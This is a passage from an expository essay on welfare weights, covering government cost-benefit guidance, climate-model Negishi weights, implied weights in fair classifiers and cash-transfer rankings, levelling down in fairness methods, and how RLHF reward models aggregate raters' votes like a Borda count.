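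This answers the objection that maximin is absurdly cautious, since the right amount of caution now depends on how much the trainer knows. It does less to justify the label, because it relies on a rule for choice under uncertainty, which Rawls distinguished from his own criterion. It also supports full worst-group training only when the trainer can't rule out any mixture of groups, even one in which every user belongs to the smallest group. A company with good records of its users can rule out some mixtures. It still has a reason not to rely on those records too heavily, because of Hashimoto's feedback loop, in which the company's own model affects who will still be using the product next year. But guarding against a gradual change in the mixture requires a much milder rule than guarding against every possible mixture.

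## Cost–benefit analysis: welfare weights argued over in public

A trainer who minimises the highest group loss builds a welfare judgment into an algorithm, where the people affected will probably never see it. Economists who advise governments make a similar judgment whenever they add up the gains and losses from a new road or safety rule, but some have had to publish and defend their weights. The UK Treasury gives a formula for the weights in *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance to government departments. The US government adopted a similar formula in November 2023 and dropped it early in 2025.

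### What a sum of money counts

In a standard cost–benefit analysis, the analyst estimates each person's willingness to pay for a policy, the most money they would give up to have it. The figure is negative for people who would lose from the policy. The analyst adds up the figures and recommends the policy if the total is above zero.

Write Wᵢ for person i's willingness to pay and λᵢ for the well-being that one more dollar brings them. If the policy's effects are small, person i's well-being changes by about λᵢWᵢ, so a utilitarian would rank policies by

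λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λₙWₙ

The standard analysis leaves out the λ's, which is equivalent to multiplying each person's change in well-being by 1/λᵢ before adding. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, λᵢ is 1 divided by income. A unit of well-being that goes to someone with $80,000 a year then counts four times as much as one that goes to someone with $20,000.

An analyst can avoid this conclusion by assuming that a dollar brings everyone the same well-being. The λ's are then equal, and the plain sum is utilitarian. Anyone who thinks a dollar does more for a poor person must accept that the plain sum gives that person's well-being less weight. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that applied work on trade and health care averages gains measured in money by default, and they cite other economists' argument that this averaging implies weights favouring people with high incomes.

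In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) takes an example from a review of criminal-justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael. Residents of a wealthy neighbourhood will pay more for protection from crime than residents of a poor one, partly because they have more money. An analysis based on willingness to pay would therefore tend to support moving police officers from the poor neighbourhood to the wealthy one.

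### Deriving an explicit weight

To put the λ's back, the analyst needs a curve that relates well-being to income. The usual choice is the alpha family again, with income y in place of utility and an exponent e in place of α, so one more dollar is worth y^(−e). Dividing by its worth at the median income gives a person on that income a weight of 1, and everyone else gets

weight = (median income / own income)^e

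The exponent, e, is called the elasticity of marginal utility. When a person's income rises by 1 per cent, the value to them of a further dollar falls by about e per cent.

The table assumes a median income of $40,000. Its last column shows the value of a project that is worth $500 to a household with an income of $80,000 and imposes a $100 cost on one with an income of $20,000.

| Exponent e | Weight at $20,000 | Weight at $80,000 | Ratio of the two | Value of the project |
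|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +400 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | +50 |
| 1.25 (proposed for the UK in 2026) | 2.38 | 0.42 | 5.7 | −28 |
| 1.3 (Green Book) | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.1 | −43 |
| 1.4 (US guidance of 2023) | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7.0 | −74 |

The project passes comfortably without weights and narrowly at e = 1, but fails at all three official or proposed values. The result switches from pass to fail at an e of about 1.16. A different median would multiply both weights by the same factor, so it could change the result only if the analyst also included unweighted costs, such as government spending.

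Official documents describe e differently. HM Treasury presents its value of 1.3 as an estimate based on international evidence. On that reading, the weights only convert money into well-being, and the weighted sum is utilitarian. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, call the same number an "inequality aversion parameter", which sounds more like a degree of moral priority. A prioritarian who accepted 1.3 as a measure of how money converts into well-being would want to add further weight for people who are worse off.

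The evidence can't fully settle the number on either reading, because people's well-being is hard to compare. Hammitt (2026) points out in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals* that every method of estimating how the value of a dollar varies with income relies on strong assumptions. Somebody therefore has to choose the weights by judgment. Hammitt adds that older people should probably get smaller weights than younger people on the same income, partly because they have fewer years left. A formula based on income alone doesn't account for age.

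### The Green Book in 2026

British departments must follow the Green Book for proposals that involve significant public spending, but they don't have to weight every proposal. Analysts can simply describe small distributional effects, but they should estimate effects on people's welfare when redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are very large. They must first adjust household incomes for size and composition, since a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must also present unweighted figures alongside any weighted ones. The formula applies only to people whose gains count, and the Treasury defines social value as value to UK residents.

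A bigger practical difficulty is finding out who ends up with the money. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how a scheme's benefits can pass into other markets. Suppose a new bus route is worth $100 a year to a tenant on $20,000. At the Green Book's exponent, the gain counts as 246. If the landlord, who has $80,000, raises the rent by the full $100, the tenant is no better off and the landlord's gain counts as 41. An analyst who counts only the tenant's initial gain will overstate the weighted benefit sixfold.

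The same sort of weight also enters British analyses through the discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits. Until the autumn of 2026 the headline rate was 3.5 per cent a year, which Freeman and Groom break down as

0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1%

The first term accounts for impatience and the last for the risk of catastrophe. The middle term multiplies an elasticity of 1 by expected growth of 2 per cent a year, because people in the future will probably be richer and so benefit less from an extra pound. After thirty years of growth at that rate, people would be 1.8 times as rich, so this term alone gives a pound they receive a weight of 0.55. An analyst who gave a pound the same weight for everyone today, whatever their income, was therefore still giving it less weight for people in the future because they were expected to be richer.

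The two exponents also differed, at 1 between generations and 1.3 between people alive now. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury had asked to review the discount rate, recommended 1.25 for both, from a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. Within that range, the weight of the poorer household in the table could be four to eight times that of the richer one.

The University of York (2026) reported in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had lowered the headline discount rate to 3 per cent. HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October but described the update only as a change to "the approach to discounting", so it is unclear whether the exponent for people alive now is still 1.3. If it has changed, the effect will usually be small.

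### Circular A-4

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees these assessments and issues the guidance for them, Circular A-4. As Robinson recounts, OMB published a draft revision of the 2003 text in April 2023 and a final version that November. The revision allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with an exponent of 1.4, and OMB kept its recommendations on weighting after public comment, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

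Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research organisation, was among the supporters. Its comment discusses a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The official analysis had listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from the recipients to the government. In an unweighted analysis, a transfer nets to zero because one side gains what the other loses. With an exponent of 1.4 and the median used above, taking $100 from a household on $20,000 and giving it to taxpayers on the median income produces a net weighted loss of $164.

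Several economists objected that OMB was changing the method itself. Kenkel told OMB that the draft departed in important ways from standard analysis based on efficiency. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that the outside experts OMB consulted mostly thought the changes to distributional analysis ill-advised. That is one commentator's reading of the experts' letters, but it suggests the opposition went beyond lobbyists and party politics.

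Other objections concern the weights' effects. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns of substantial inefficiency when agencies apply them to property losses. Suppose a flood would do $1,000 of damage to a household with an income of $20,000. Preventing that damage would count as 2,639 weighted dollars, so an agency could justify spending $2,000 of median taxpayers' money on a flood wall. Paying the household $1,000 after the flood would cover the damage at half the cost. For a household with an income of $80,000, preventing the same damage would count as only 379 weighted dollars, so a $500 wall would fail the cost–benefit test.

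Welfare weights can also make lives count unequally. People with higher incomes will generally pay more to reduce their risk of dying. Every life would count equally only if this willingness to pay rose with income exactly as fast as the weight fell, and the article argues that current evidence does not support this. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, for example, and the weight is proportional to income raised to the power −1.4, then saving a person on $20,000 counts about 1.7 times as much as saving a person on $80,000. Agencies can avoid this by using one unweighted value for everyone's life, but they would then be weighting property losses, such as a flooded house, by income without doing the same for deaths.

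Agencies had little time to test the weights in practice. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, came from the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, as a participant recalls in Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). Early in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the revision and restored the 2003 text, which has no income weights and calls for agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

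### Negishi weights in climate models

Economists who model climate policy have to weigh countries against each other in much the same way. In models such as William Nordhaus's RICE, they divide the world into regions and look for the path of investment and emissions that gives the highest weighted sum of the regions' well-being. If everyone has the same weight and a dollar helps the poor more than the rich, the best path moves huge sums from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happens to the climate. Most modellers did not want to recommend this, and no government was planning it.

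Modellers stopped their models from moving income between regions by using weights named after the economist Takashi Negishi. In 1960 Negishi showed that a competitive market's outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities if each person's weight is 1/λ, where λ is what another dollar is worth to them. Modellers start with a guess at the weights, solve for the best path, and adjust the weights until the solution no longer moves income between regions.

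An unweighted cost–benefit analysis implies these same weights. Suppose a rich region has $80,000 a head, a poor one has $20,000, and e is 1. Another dollar adds a quarter as much to the well-being of a person in the rich region as it would in the poor one, but the model gives that person's well-being four times the weight. The two factors cancel, so moving the dollar from one region to the other doesn't change the model's total.

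Elizabeth Stanton criticised this in 2011, arguing that the weights build the existing distribution of income into the objective, usually without readers noticing. Suppose climate damage costs each region 1 per cent of its income. With logarithmic utility, people in both regions lose the same amount of well-being, but the model gives each person's loss in the poor region a quarter of the weight it gives in the rich one. Stanton also found the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar for less when it goes to richer people in the future but not when it goes to people in richer regions in the same year.

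Someone looking for the cheapest way to cut emissions, given the world's present inequality, has a reason to exclude transfers, but a modeller can do that by forbidding them directly and giving everyone equal weight. With e = 1, the rich region in the model's solution then keeps cutting until its last tonne costs four times as much as the poor region's. The same total cut would cost less if the poor region did more of it and the rich region paid, but that payment would be a forbidden transfer.

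### Separating efficiency from distribution

Economists who prefer unweighted totals usually appeal to a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael use this test to defend cost–benefit analysis despite their example about the police, and they ask for a careful parallel analysis of equity. Manski complains that they give no guidance on the equity analysis, and he calls the compensation a "fictional" redistribution.

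The test can also rank policies inconsistently. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that policy B can have a higher average money gain than policy A when both are measured from the status quo, even though a direct move from A to B has a negative average gain. They propose reporting the median person's gain beside the mean. The median avoids comparing one person's well-being with another's but ignores how much the losers lose.

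A better argument for separation is that taxes redistribute more cheaply. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument about legal rules in 1994, and it also applies to regulations. If the project in the table were reversed, so that a rule took $500 from the household on $80,000 and gave $100 to the household on $20,000, it would pass at the Green Book's exponent, with a value of +43. Any such rule would pass if it gave the poorer household more than about 16 cents for each dollar it took from the richer one. A tax that took the same $500 would have to be very wasteful to deliver less than $100, even after administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. The tax would therefore leave the poorer household better off than the rule would, at no extra cost to the richer one.

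I find this convincing as a reason to prefer the tax when both are on offer.

 

An agency writing a regulation usually can't offer the tax, though, and the legislature may never pass it. If the agency rejects the rule because a tax would be better, and the tax never passes, the poorer household gets nothing. The losses also won't even out over many projects, because willingness to pay tends to rise with income in each of them. Income-based taxes and income weights both miss people whose losses have little to do with income, such as those who live beside the new road.

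The case for explicit weights is about measurement and holds even if regulation is a poor way to redistribute. Equitable Growth argues that a dollar's worth of impact should stand for the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. An unweighted total also relies on a view about what a dollar is worth to different people, and readers can dispute that view more easily when the analyst states it. OMB published the exponent it used to set its weights, so critics could work out what those weights implied for floods and deaths.

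The British rule requires weighted and unweighted figures to appear side by side, so each side of the debate gets the figure it prefers, but a minister still has to decide. For the project in the table, the two figures are +400 and −43. A minister who approves it on those figures alone is acting as if e were below 1.16, and an observer could infer that from the decision.

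## Fair classifiers: reading off the implied welfare weights

Working out a minister's exponent from an approved project is a small example of the inverse optimum method from public finance. The method starts from a policy, assumes that it maximises some weighted sum of people's well-being, and solves for the weights, whereas economists usually choose the weights first and then look for the best policy. They have mostly applied the inverse method to income tax, but it also works for classifiers, the models used to decide who gets a loan or an interview.

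Suppose a programme has one place, and officials award it to maximise weighted well-being. If they choose a household that would gain 2 units of well-being over one that would gain 5, they must give the chosen household at least 2.5 times the other's weight. If they choose the household that would gain 5, its weight must be at least 0.4 times the other's, so they could be giving it more weight, the same weight or less. Someone who knows only which household got the place, and not how much each would gain, can't tell whether the officials gave it more weight than the other.

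### Mexico's cash transfers

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos (about $20) a month. Officials ranked the households in poor villages by a poverty score. They also randomised when villages joined, with 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation starting in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. Comparing the two groups shows how much each kind of household gained. On average the programme raised consumption by about 16 per cent and slightly reduced children's sick days, but made almost no difference to missed school.

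The researchers then looked for the numbers that best reproduced the officials' ranking, if the value of paying a household is

w × (1 + 6.07 × rise in log consumption − 0.48 × rise in missed school days − 0.05 × rise in sick days)

Here w is the household's welfare weight, and the 1 is the value of making the payment regardless of its measured effects. The weight can depend on five characteristics, and the table shows four of them. The figures are natural logarithms, so −0.174 means the weight is multiplied by 0.84.

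| Characteristic | Effect on priority in the ranking | Effect on implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | +0.116 | +0.104 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

Indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar ones, but this need not reflect favouritism, since they also gained much more consumption from the programme. Suppose an indigenous household's log consumption would rise by 0.25 and a similar non-indigenous household's by 0.05. With equal weights, paying them is worth 2.52 and 1.30 respectively. Multiplying the first figure by the indigenous household's lower weight of 0.84 gives 2.12, so that household still ranks higher. When Björkegren and colleagues gave every household the same weight, the effect of being indigenous on priority rose from 0.606 to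 1.987.

The income figure is easier to interpret. The logarithm already makes an extra peso count for more in a poor household. On top of that, doubling a household's income lowers the household's weight by 12 per cent, as a prioritarian would want.

The negative weight on indigenous households is fragile. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) estimated a weight 11.7 per cent lower than for other households, compared with 16 per cent lower in the final version. More importantly, the weight becomes positive if consumption enters in pesos instead of logarithms, though it is still much smaller relative to the others than the ranking alone would suggest. The better-supported conclusion is therefore that larger benefits explain much of these households' priority. Whether the programme also slightly disfavoured them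 depends on how the analyst enters consumption.

We also can't infer from the weights what the officials intended. They built the score to predict which households had low incomes, and its formula contains no estimate of how much each household would gain.

### How much data the method needs

Even with a randomised trial and a complete ranking of 7,767 households, the estimates for PROGRESA vary widely in precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of household size on the weight is 0.082 to 0.118, but for the value of a child's sick day it is −0.52 to 0.56, so the data don't show whether the ranking counts sickness as bad. Björkegren and colleagues also had to assume that each outcome has the same value in every household, because the sample was too small to estimate separate values. The estimates will usually be less precise if an analyst knows only who was eligible, not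 the full ranking.

If every characteristic that affects a household's benefit can also affect its weight, weights alone can explain any ranking. The researchers therefore assumed that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household, affect how much it gains but not its weight. If officials did care about such a characteristic, the estimates will be wrong however many households the data include.

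In a simpler case, suppose an observer knows that a minister's exponent e is between 0 and 2 and tries to estimate it from the minister's decisions to approve or reject projects. Each decision shows whether e is above or below the value at which that project switches from pass to fail. If those values are scattered evenly at random, it takes about 40 decisions to narrow e to a range of 0.1. An observer who could choose the projects would need only five, because each decision could halve the remaining range. These figures assume the minister is perfectly consistent. If the minister makes random errors of judgment, halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many decisions.

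### From weights back to a policy

Analysts can compare the implied weights with what people say they want. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 residents of Mexico in 2023, and the median answers gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight (+0.065). The government's poverty score, as revised in 2003, implied almost the same weight (+0.062). VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) recommends checking proposed policies this way before adopting them. For example, a local charity could work out the weights implied by a vaccine distribution plan and present them at a public hearing.

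Analysts can also start with the values and derive the ranking. For example, if officials kept PROGRESA's implied weights on households but cared only about school attendance, they would give priority to richer households. Missed school would fall from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child a month, but consumption would be slightly lower.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) builds value judgments into the training loss. It trains a model to divide a fixed budget among households using only imperfect signs of how poor each one is. Training minimises the expected loss from households' living standards after the transfers, using a loss function chosen to reflect the aim of reducing poverty.

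The choice of loss then determines who gets the money, even among losses that all measure poverty. Suppose the poverty line is 10, two people have incomes of 9 and 4, and there is one unit to give away. If the loss is the number of people below the line, the money goes to the person with 9, who then escapes poverty. This loss gives no weight to the poorer person's gain, since an income of 5 is still below the line. If the loss is the sum of squared shortfalls, the money goes to the person with 4, since that lowers the loss by 11 instead of 1. If it is the plain sum of shortfalls, the two are tied.

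### Welfare weights for a classifier

Hu and Chen apply the inverse method to classifiers. They give their welfare-maximising planner the same total amount of a good to distribute as the classifier handed out. At the planner's best allocation, moving a little of the good from one person to another can't raise the total. Each person's weight times the gain from a little more of the good, mᵢ, must therefore be the same number k for everyone, so

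wᵢ = k / mᵢ

If a little more of the good would add 0.2 to Ann's utility and 0.1 to Bob's, their weights are one third and two thirds. These are the same as the Negishi weights in the climate models, and they again give the most weight to the people whom a little more of the good would help least. The proof uses only the final allocation, so it applies whether or not the trainer imposed a fairness constraint.

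The formula is less informative for yes-or-no decisions, where Hu and Chen replace mᵢ with the person's whole gain from being accepted. That gain doesn't depend on whom the classifier accepts, so every classifier that accepts the same number of people gets the same weights. The planner is indifferent between these classifiers at those weights. The inequalities used for the two households at the start of this section are more informative because they at least rule out some weights.

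The available classifiers may also be unable to produce a planner's preferred allocation. For classifiers that divide people with a straight boundary, Hu and Chen give an algorithm that lists every possible division. For n people with d features each, the number of steps grows as n^d × d. With 1,000 people, two features require about two million steps and ten features require 10³¹, so the method is practical only for very simple models.

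### When a stricter constraint helps nobody

Fairness constraints usually limit some gap between groups. Hu and Chen study a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each person a score and accepts those who score above zero. The constraint caps the covariance between scores and group membership at ε, which in effect limits the gap between the groups' average scores, so a smaller ε is stricter. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are accepted.

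The weakness is that the groups' average scores can move closer together while fewer people in each group score above zero. Here is an invented case with three people in each group.

| Constraint | Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Gap in average score | Accepted in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 4, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −5 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Stricter | 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |

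Hu and Chen prove that training can have this kind of effect. Their argument follows the classifier as the trainer gradually lowers ε:

1. As long as the constraint affects the solution, each reduction in ε raises the loss, because the trainer has fewer models to choose from.
2. A small enough reduction moves the boundary without changing anyone's decision. Both groups are exactly as well off as before, and the trainer is worse off.
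3. At certain values of ε, someone's decision does change. If that person goes from accepted to rejected, their group loses, the other group gains nothing, and the trainer's loss is still higher.
4. Whether a change is a rejection or an acceptance depends on where people's features lie in relation to the boundary. A group's welfare can therefore rise and fall repeatedly as ε shrinks.

They traced these changes on the Adult dataset, where the task is again to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the two groups. The constraint had no effect when ε was above about 0.175. Below that, each group's share of positive decisions went up and down as the constraint tightened. Some stricter settings were worse than looser ones for the people classified and for the trainer.

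A decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle. The result doesn't show how often stricter constraints do harm, and it assumes that acceptance is always good for a person. Someone who can't repay a loan may be better off without it, and in the Adult data a positive decision is only a prediction that someone has a high income, and making that prediction benefits nobody.

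The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that every classification maximises some weighted sum of welfare, because that result sets the planner's budget to however much the classifier handed out. An outcome that is worse for everyone can't maximise any sum with positive weights if the better outcome is within budget. But if a stricter constraint cuts acceptances from four to two, the planner has only two to distribute, and the better outcome exceeds the budget. The inferred weights describe how the classifier divided the good, but not whether it could have provided more.

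### A floor on average utility

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, choose the welfare function first and build it into training. They give each person a benefit, b, that depends on how favourable the prediction is compared with the truth. If a model sets salaries, for example, b can be the predicted figure minus the deserved one, plus 1, so that an accurate prediction gives a benefit of 1. The trainer minimises the ordinary loss, but only among models for which

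(b₁^r + … + bₙ^r) / n ≥ τ, with r between 0 and 1

This average ranks outcomes the same way the alpha family does when α = 1 − r. The floor τ determines how much accuracy the trainer must give up if the two aims conflict.

Their main example compares four predictors for five people. The table uses r = 0.5, which means averaging the square roots.

| Predictor | Benefits | Mean | Mean of square roots | Lowest |
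|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 for all | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 for all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.78 |

Predictors 1 and 2 have the same mean, so the more equal one wins, and predictor 3 beats predictor 4 for the same reason. Predictor 1 is better than predictor 4 on a measure of inequality alone, but Heidari and colleagues favour predictor 4, because it gives one person 0.02 less and the other four between 0.1 and 0.5 more.

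They justify this by asking the trainer to imagine being one of the five, without knowing which, and to choose the predictor that a risk-averse person would want. They credit the idea to Rawls, but the person they describe is Harsanyi's observer. Under Rawls's own criterion, the best predictor is the one with the highest minimum benefit, which here is predictor 1 (0.8 against 0.78).

In experiments with records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and with crime rates in US communities, a higher floor reduced inequality in benefits but also lowered accuracy. The gap between racial groups in false negatives, here people who deserved the better label and got the worse one, shrank to zero. This is less impressive than it sounds, because as τ rose, training made everyone's prediction more favourable by increasing the intercept, a constant added to every prediction, until nobody got a worse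 label than they deserved. In the community data, the gap between groups' average predictions narrowed at first but then widened again, since adding the same constant to everyone's prediction leaves a gap unchanged.

Unlike Hu and Chen's planner, this trainer has no budget. Welfare is highest when everyone gets the best possible label, and the only reason not to give everyone that label is the loss of accuracy. That may suit a tool whose favourable predictions use no scarce resources and harm nobody. But the measure counts only the benefits to the people classified, so a lender with limited funds would need to add the cost of its loans, and a court concerned with public safety would need to add the risk to the public.

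### Levelling down and the case for parity

Heidari and colleagues wanted a measure that would not reward equality achieved by making people worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods do reward this. Requiring parity between groups doesn't specify the level at which they should be equal. A classifier can satisfy a requirement of equal acceptance rates, for instance, by accepting everyone or no one. Engineers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, which tends to make the better-served group worse off.

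Their example is a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 60 of every 100 cancers in Black patients and 80 of every 100 in white patients. Suppose also that changing a group's detection rate by x points in either direction lowers accuracy by x² units, because the trainer changes the least certain predictions first.

| Change | Black patients | White patients | Cost in accuracy |
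|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lower figure to match the higher | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Meet in the middle | 70 | 70 | 200 |
| Raise the lower figure and stop | 70 | 80 | 100 |

A trainer who wants parity with the least loss of accuracy moves both groups' detection rates to 70%, between their original levels. Closing only half the gap, with rates of 70% for Black patients and 80% for white patients, helps Black patients just as much, loses half as much accuracy and catches ten more of every hundred cancers among white patients. Any weighted sum of the two groups' results with positive weights is higher at 70 and 80 than at 70 and 70. A trainer who insists on closing the whole gap is therefore giving extra detections among white patients a negative weight, much as GIFAIR-FL gave the best-served user one when its penalty was large.

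Mittelstadt and colleagues adapted the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular open-source fairness toolkit, and ran it on the Adult data with three measures of parity. Each time, the toolkit closed the gap partly by lowering the result of the better-off group, which was men on two measures and women on the third. They saw the same pattern with IBM's AI Fairness 360. Standard reports make this hard to notice because they give only the gap, not each group's result. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show the reductions were avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the average detection rate of every group.

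Defenders of parity can reply that equality matters for reasons other than welfare. Strict egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody. Few philosophers think equality is all that matters, but many value it alongside welfare and could accept a small loss of welfare for a large gain in equality. Others value equality for its effects on how people live together, because large differences can make the worse-off servile and the better-off arrogant.

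Levelling down can also remove an unfair advantage. US colleges have historically spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to raise every programme to the same level. Cutting some of the men's funding may be the only way to reach a fair baseline. The argument is strongest for things people compete over, where one person's advantage is another's disadvantage.

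The social meaning of a policy can count for or against levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure treated everyone alike but still expressed contempt for Black residents, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1971. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. No couple gained a licence, but gay and lesbian residents understood the suspension as support for their claim to equal status.

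These arguments give little support to the cancer tool that meets in the middle. Detecting a white patient's cancer doesn't normally prevent anyone from detecting a Black patient's, and missing it doesn't express respect for anyone. The case changes if a hospital can afford only a fixed number of follow-up scans, because fewer scans for one group can then allow more for the other. The reduction then benefits someone, so it is no longer levelling down.

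Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate that every group must reach. With a minimum of 70 detections per hundred, the smallest change that meets it in the example is to raise the detection rate for Black patients to 70 and leave the other group's rate at 80. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and once a group reaches it, the rule gives that group no further priority, however large the remaining gap.

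## Reward models: what pooling raters' comparisons adds up

Companies that tune chatbots collect votes on which of two answers is better, pool the votes, and train a model to give every answer one score. This combines the opinions of people who disagree about the same answers, but the companies rarely make a deliberate value judgment at this stage, unlike someone who sets a minimum detection rate for a cancer tool. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss functions used in this kind of training as implicit rules for combining preferences, which engineers often adopt without examining them as such.

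### From votes to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some sent in by customers and some written by the contractors themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
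2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score.
3. The researchers tuned the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the third step, a penalty usually keeps the tuned model close to the one from the first step.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

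chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where r is the score. If two answers have the same score, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, by minimising the sum over all votes of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

This formula has no term for the person who voted. Every comparison counts equally, so a rater who supplies 90 comparisons has 90 times the influence of a rater who supplies one. Unlike the losses in a keyboard or a classifier, this loss measures how badly the scores predict votes, and a rater whose votes are predicted badly is not necessarily badly off. To find out who gains, we have to work out which answers get the highest scores.

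Pooling would be harmless if all raters had the same tastes and differed only through random slips, because the slips would average out. Pooling also works well where people mostly agree. InstructGPT's contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. But Ouyang and colleagues left open how such models perform where people disagree, and in those cases the formula treats a difference in values as a random slip.

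### Scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what the pooled scores represent when raters disagree, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the trainer has unlimited votes for one prompt, on pairs of answers drawn at random from a fixed pool, and can give each answer any score.

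1. Raising answer y's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to a difference between two averages over the pool: the win rate that the scores predict for y, and the win rate y actually has.
2. At the best scores, no small change lowers the loss, so the two averages are equal for every answer.
3. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, and therefore a higher average.
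4. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the actual average win rates.

An option's average win rate against a randomly drawn alternative is called its Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of raters rank answer A over B over C, and the other 40 per cent rank B over C over A. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the win rates are as follows.

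| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **0.7** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters think A is the best answer. B's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. Three scores can't reproduce all three win rates, so the fit matches each answer's average win rate but not the rates for individual pairs.

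This need not be a bad outcome, since everyone ranks B first or second. If each rater's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the average utilities are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, the same as the Borda scores, and a utilitarian would also choose B. But suppose the 60 per cent get a utility of only 0.1 from B, barely more than from C. B's average falls to 0.46, and a utilitarian would now choose A. Pooling still picks B, because the rankings and therefore the Borda scores are unchanged. It agrees with the utilitarian here only while the 60 per cent get a utility of more than one third from B. Halpern and colleagues note an old criticism of the Borda count, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

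Raters can also gain by voting tactically, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60 per cent who want A pretend to like B least and vote for C over B, B's score drops to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6.

### When slight preferences outvote strong ones

With only two answers, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote, which may not reflect how much people care. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 55 slightly prefer A and would each gain 1 unit of utility from getting it instead of B, while 45 strongly prefer B and would each gain 4 units from getting it instead of A. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins by 55 to 45. But if everyone gets A instead of B, the first group gains 55 units in total and the second loses 180.

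Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families pay for college. After training on users' votes, the chatbot mentions the grants less. Most users get slightly more relevant answers, but some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college.

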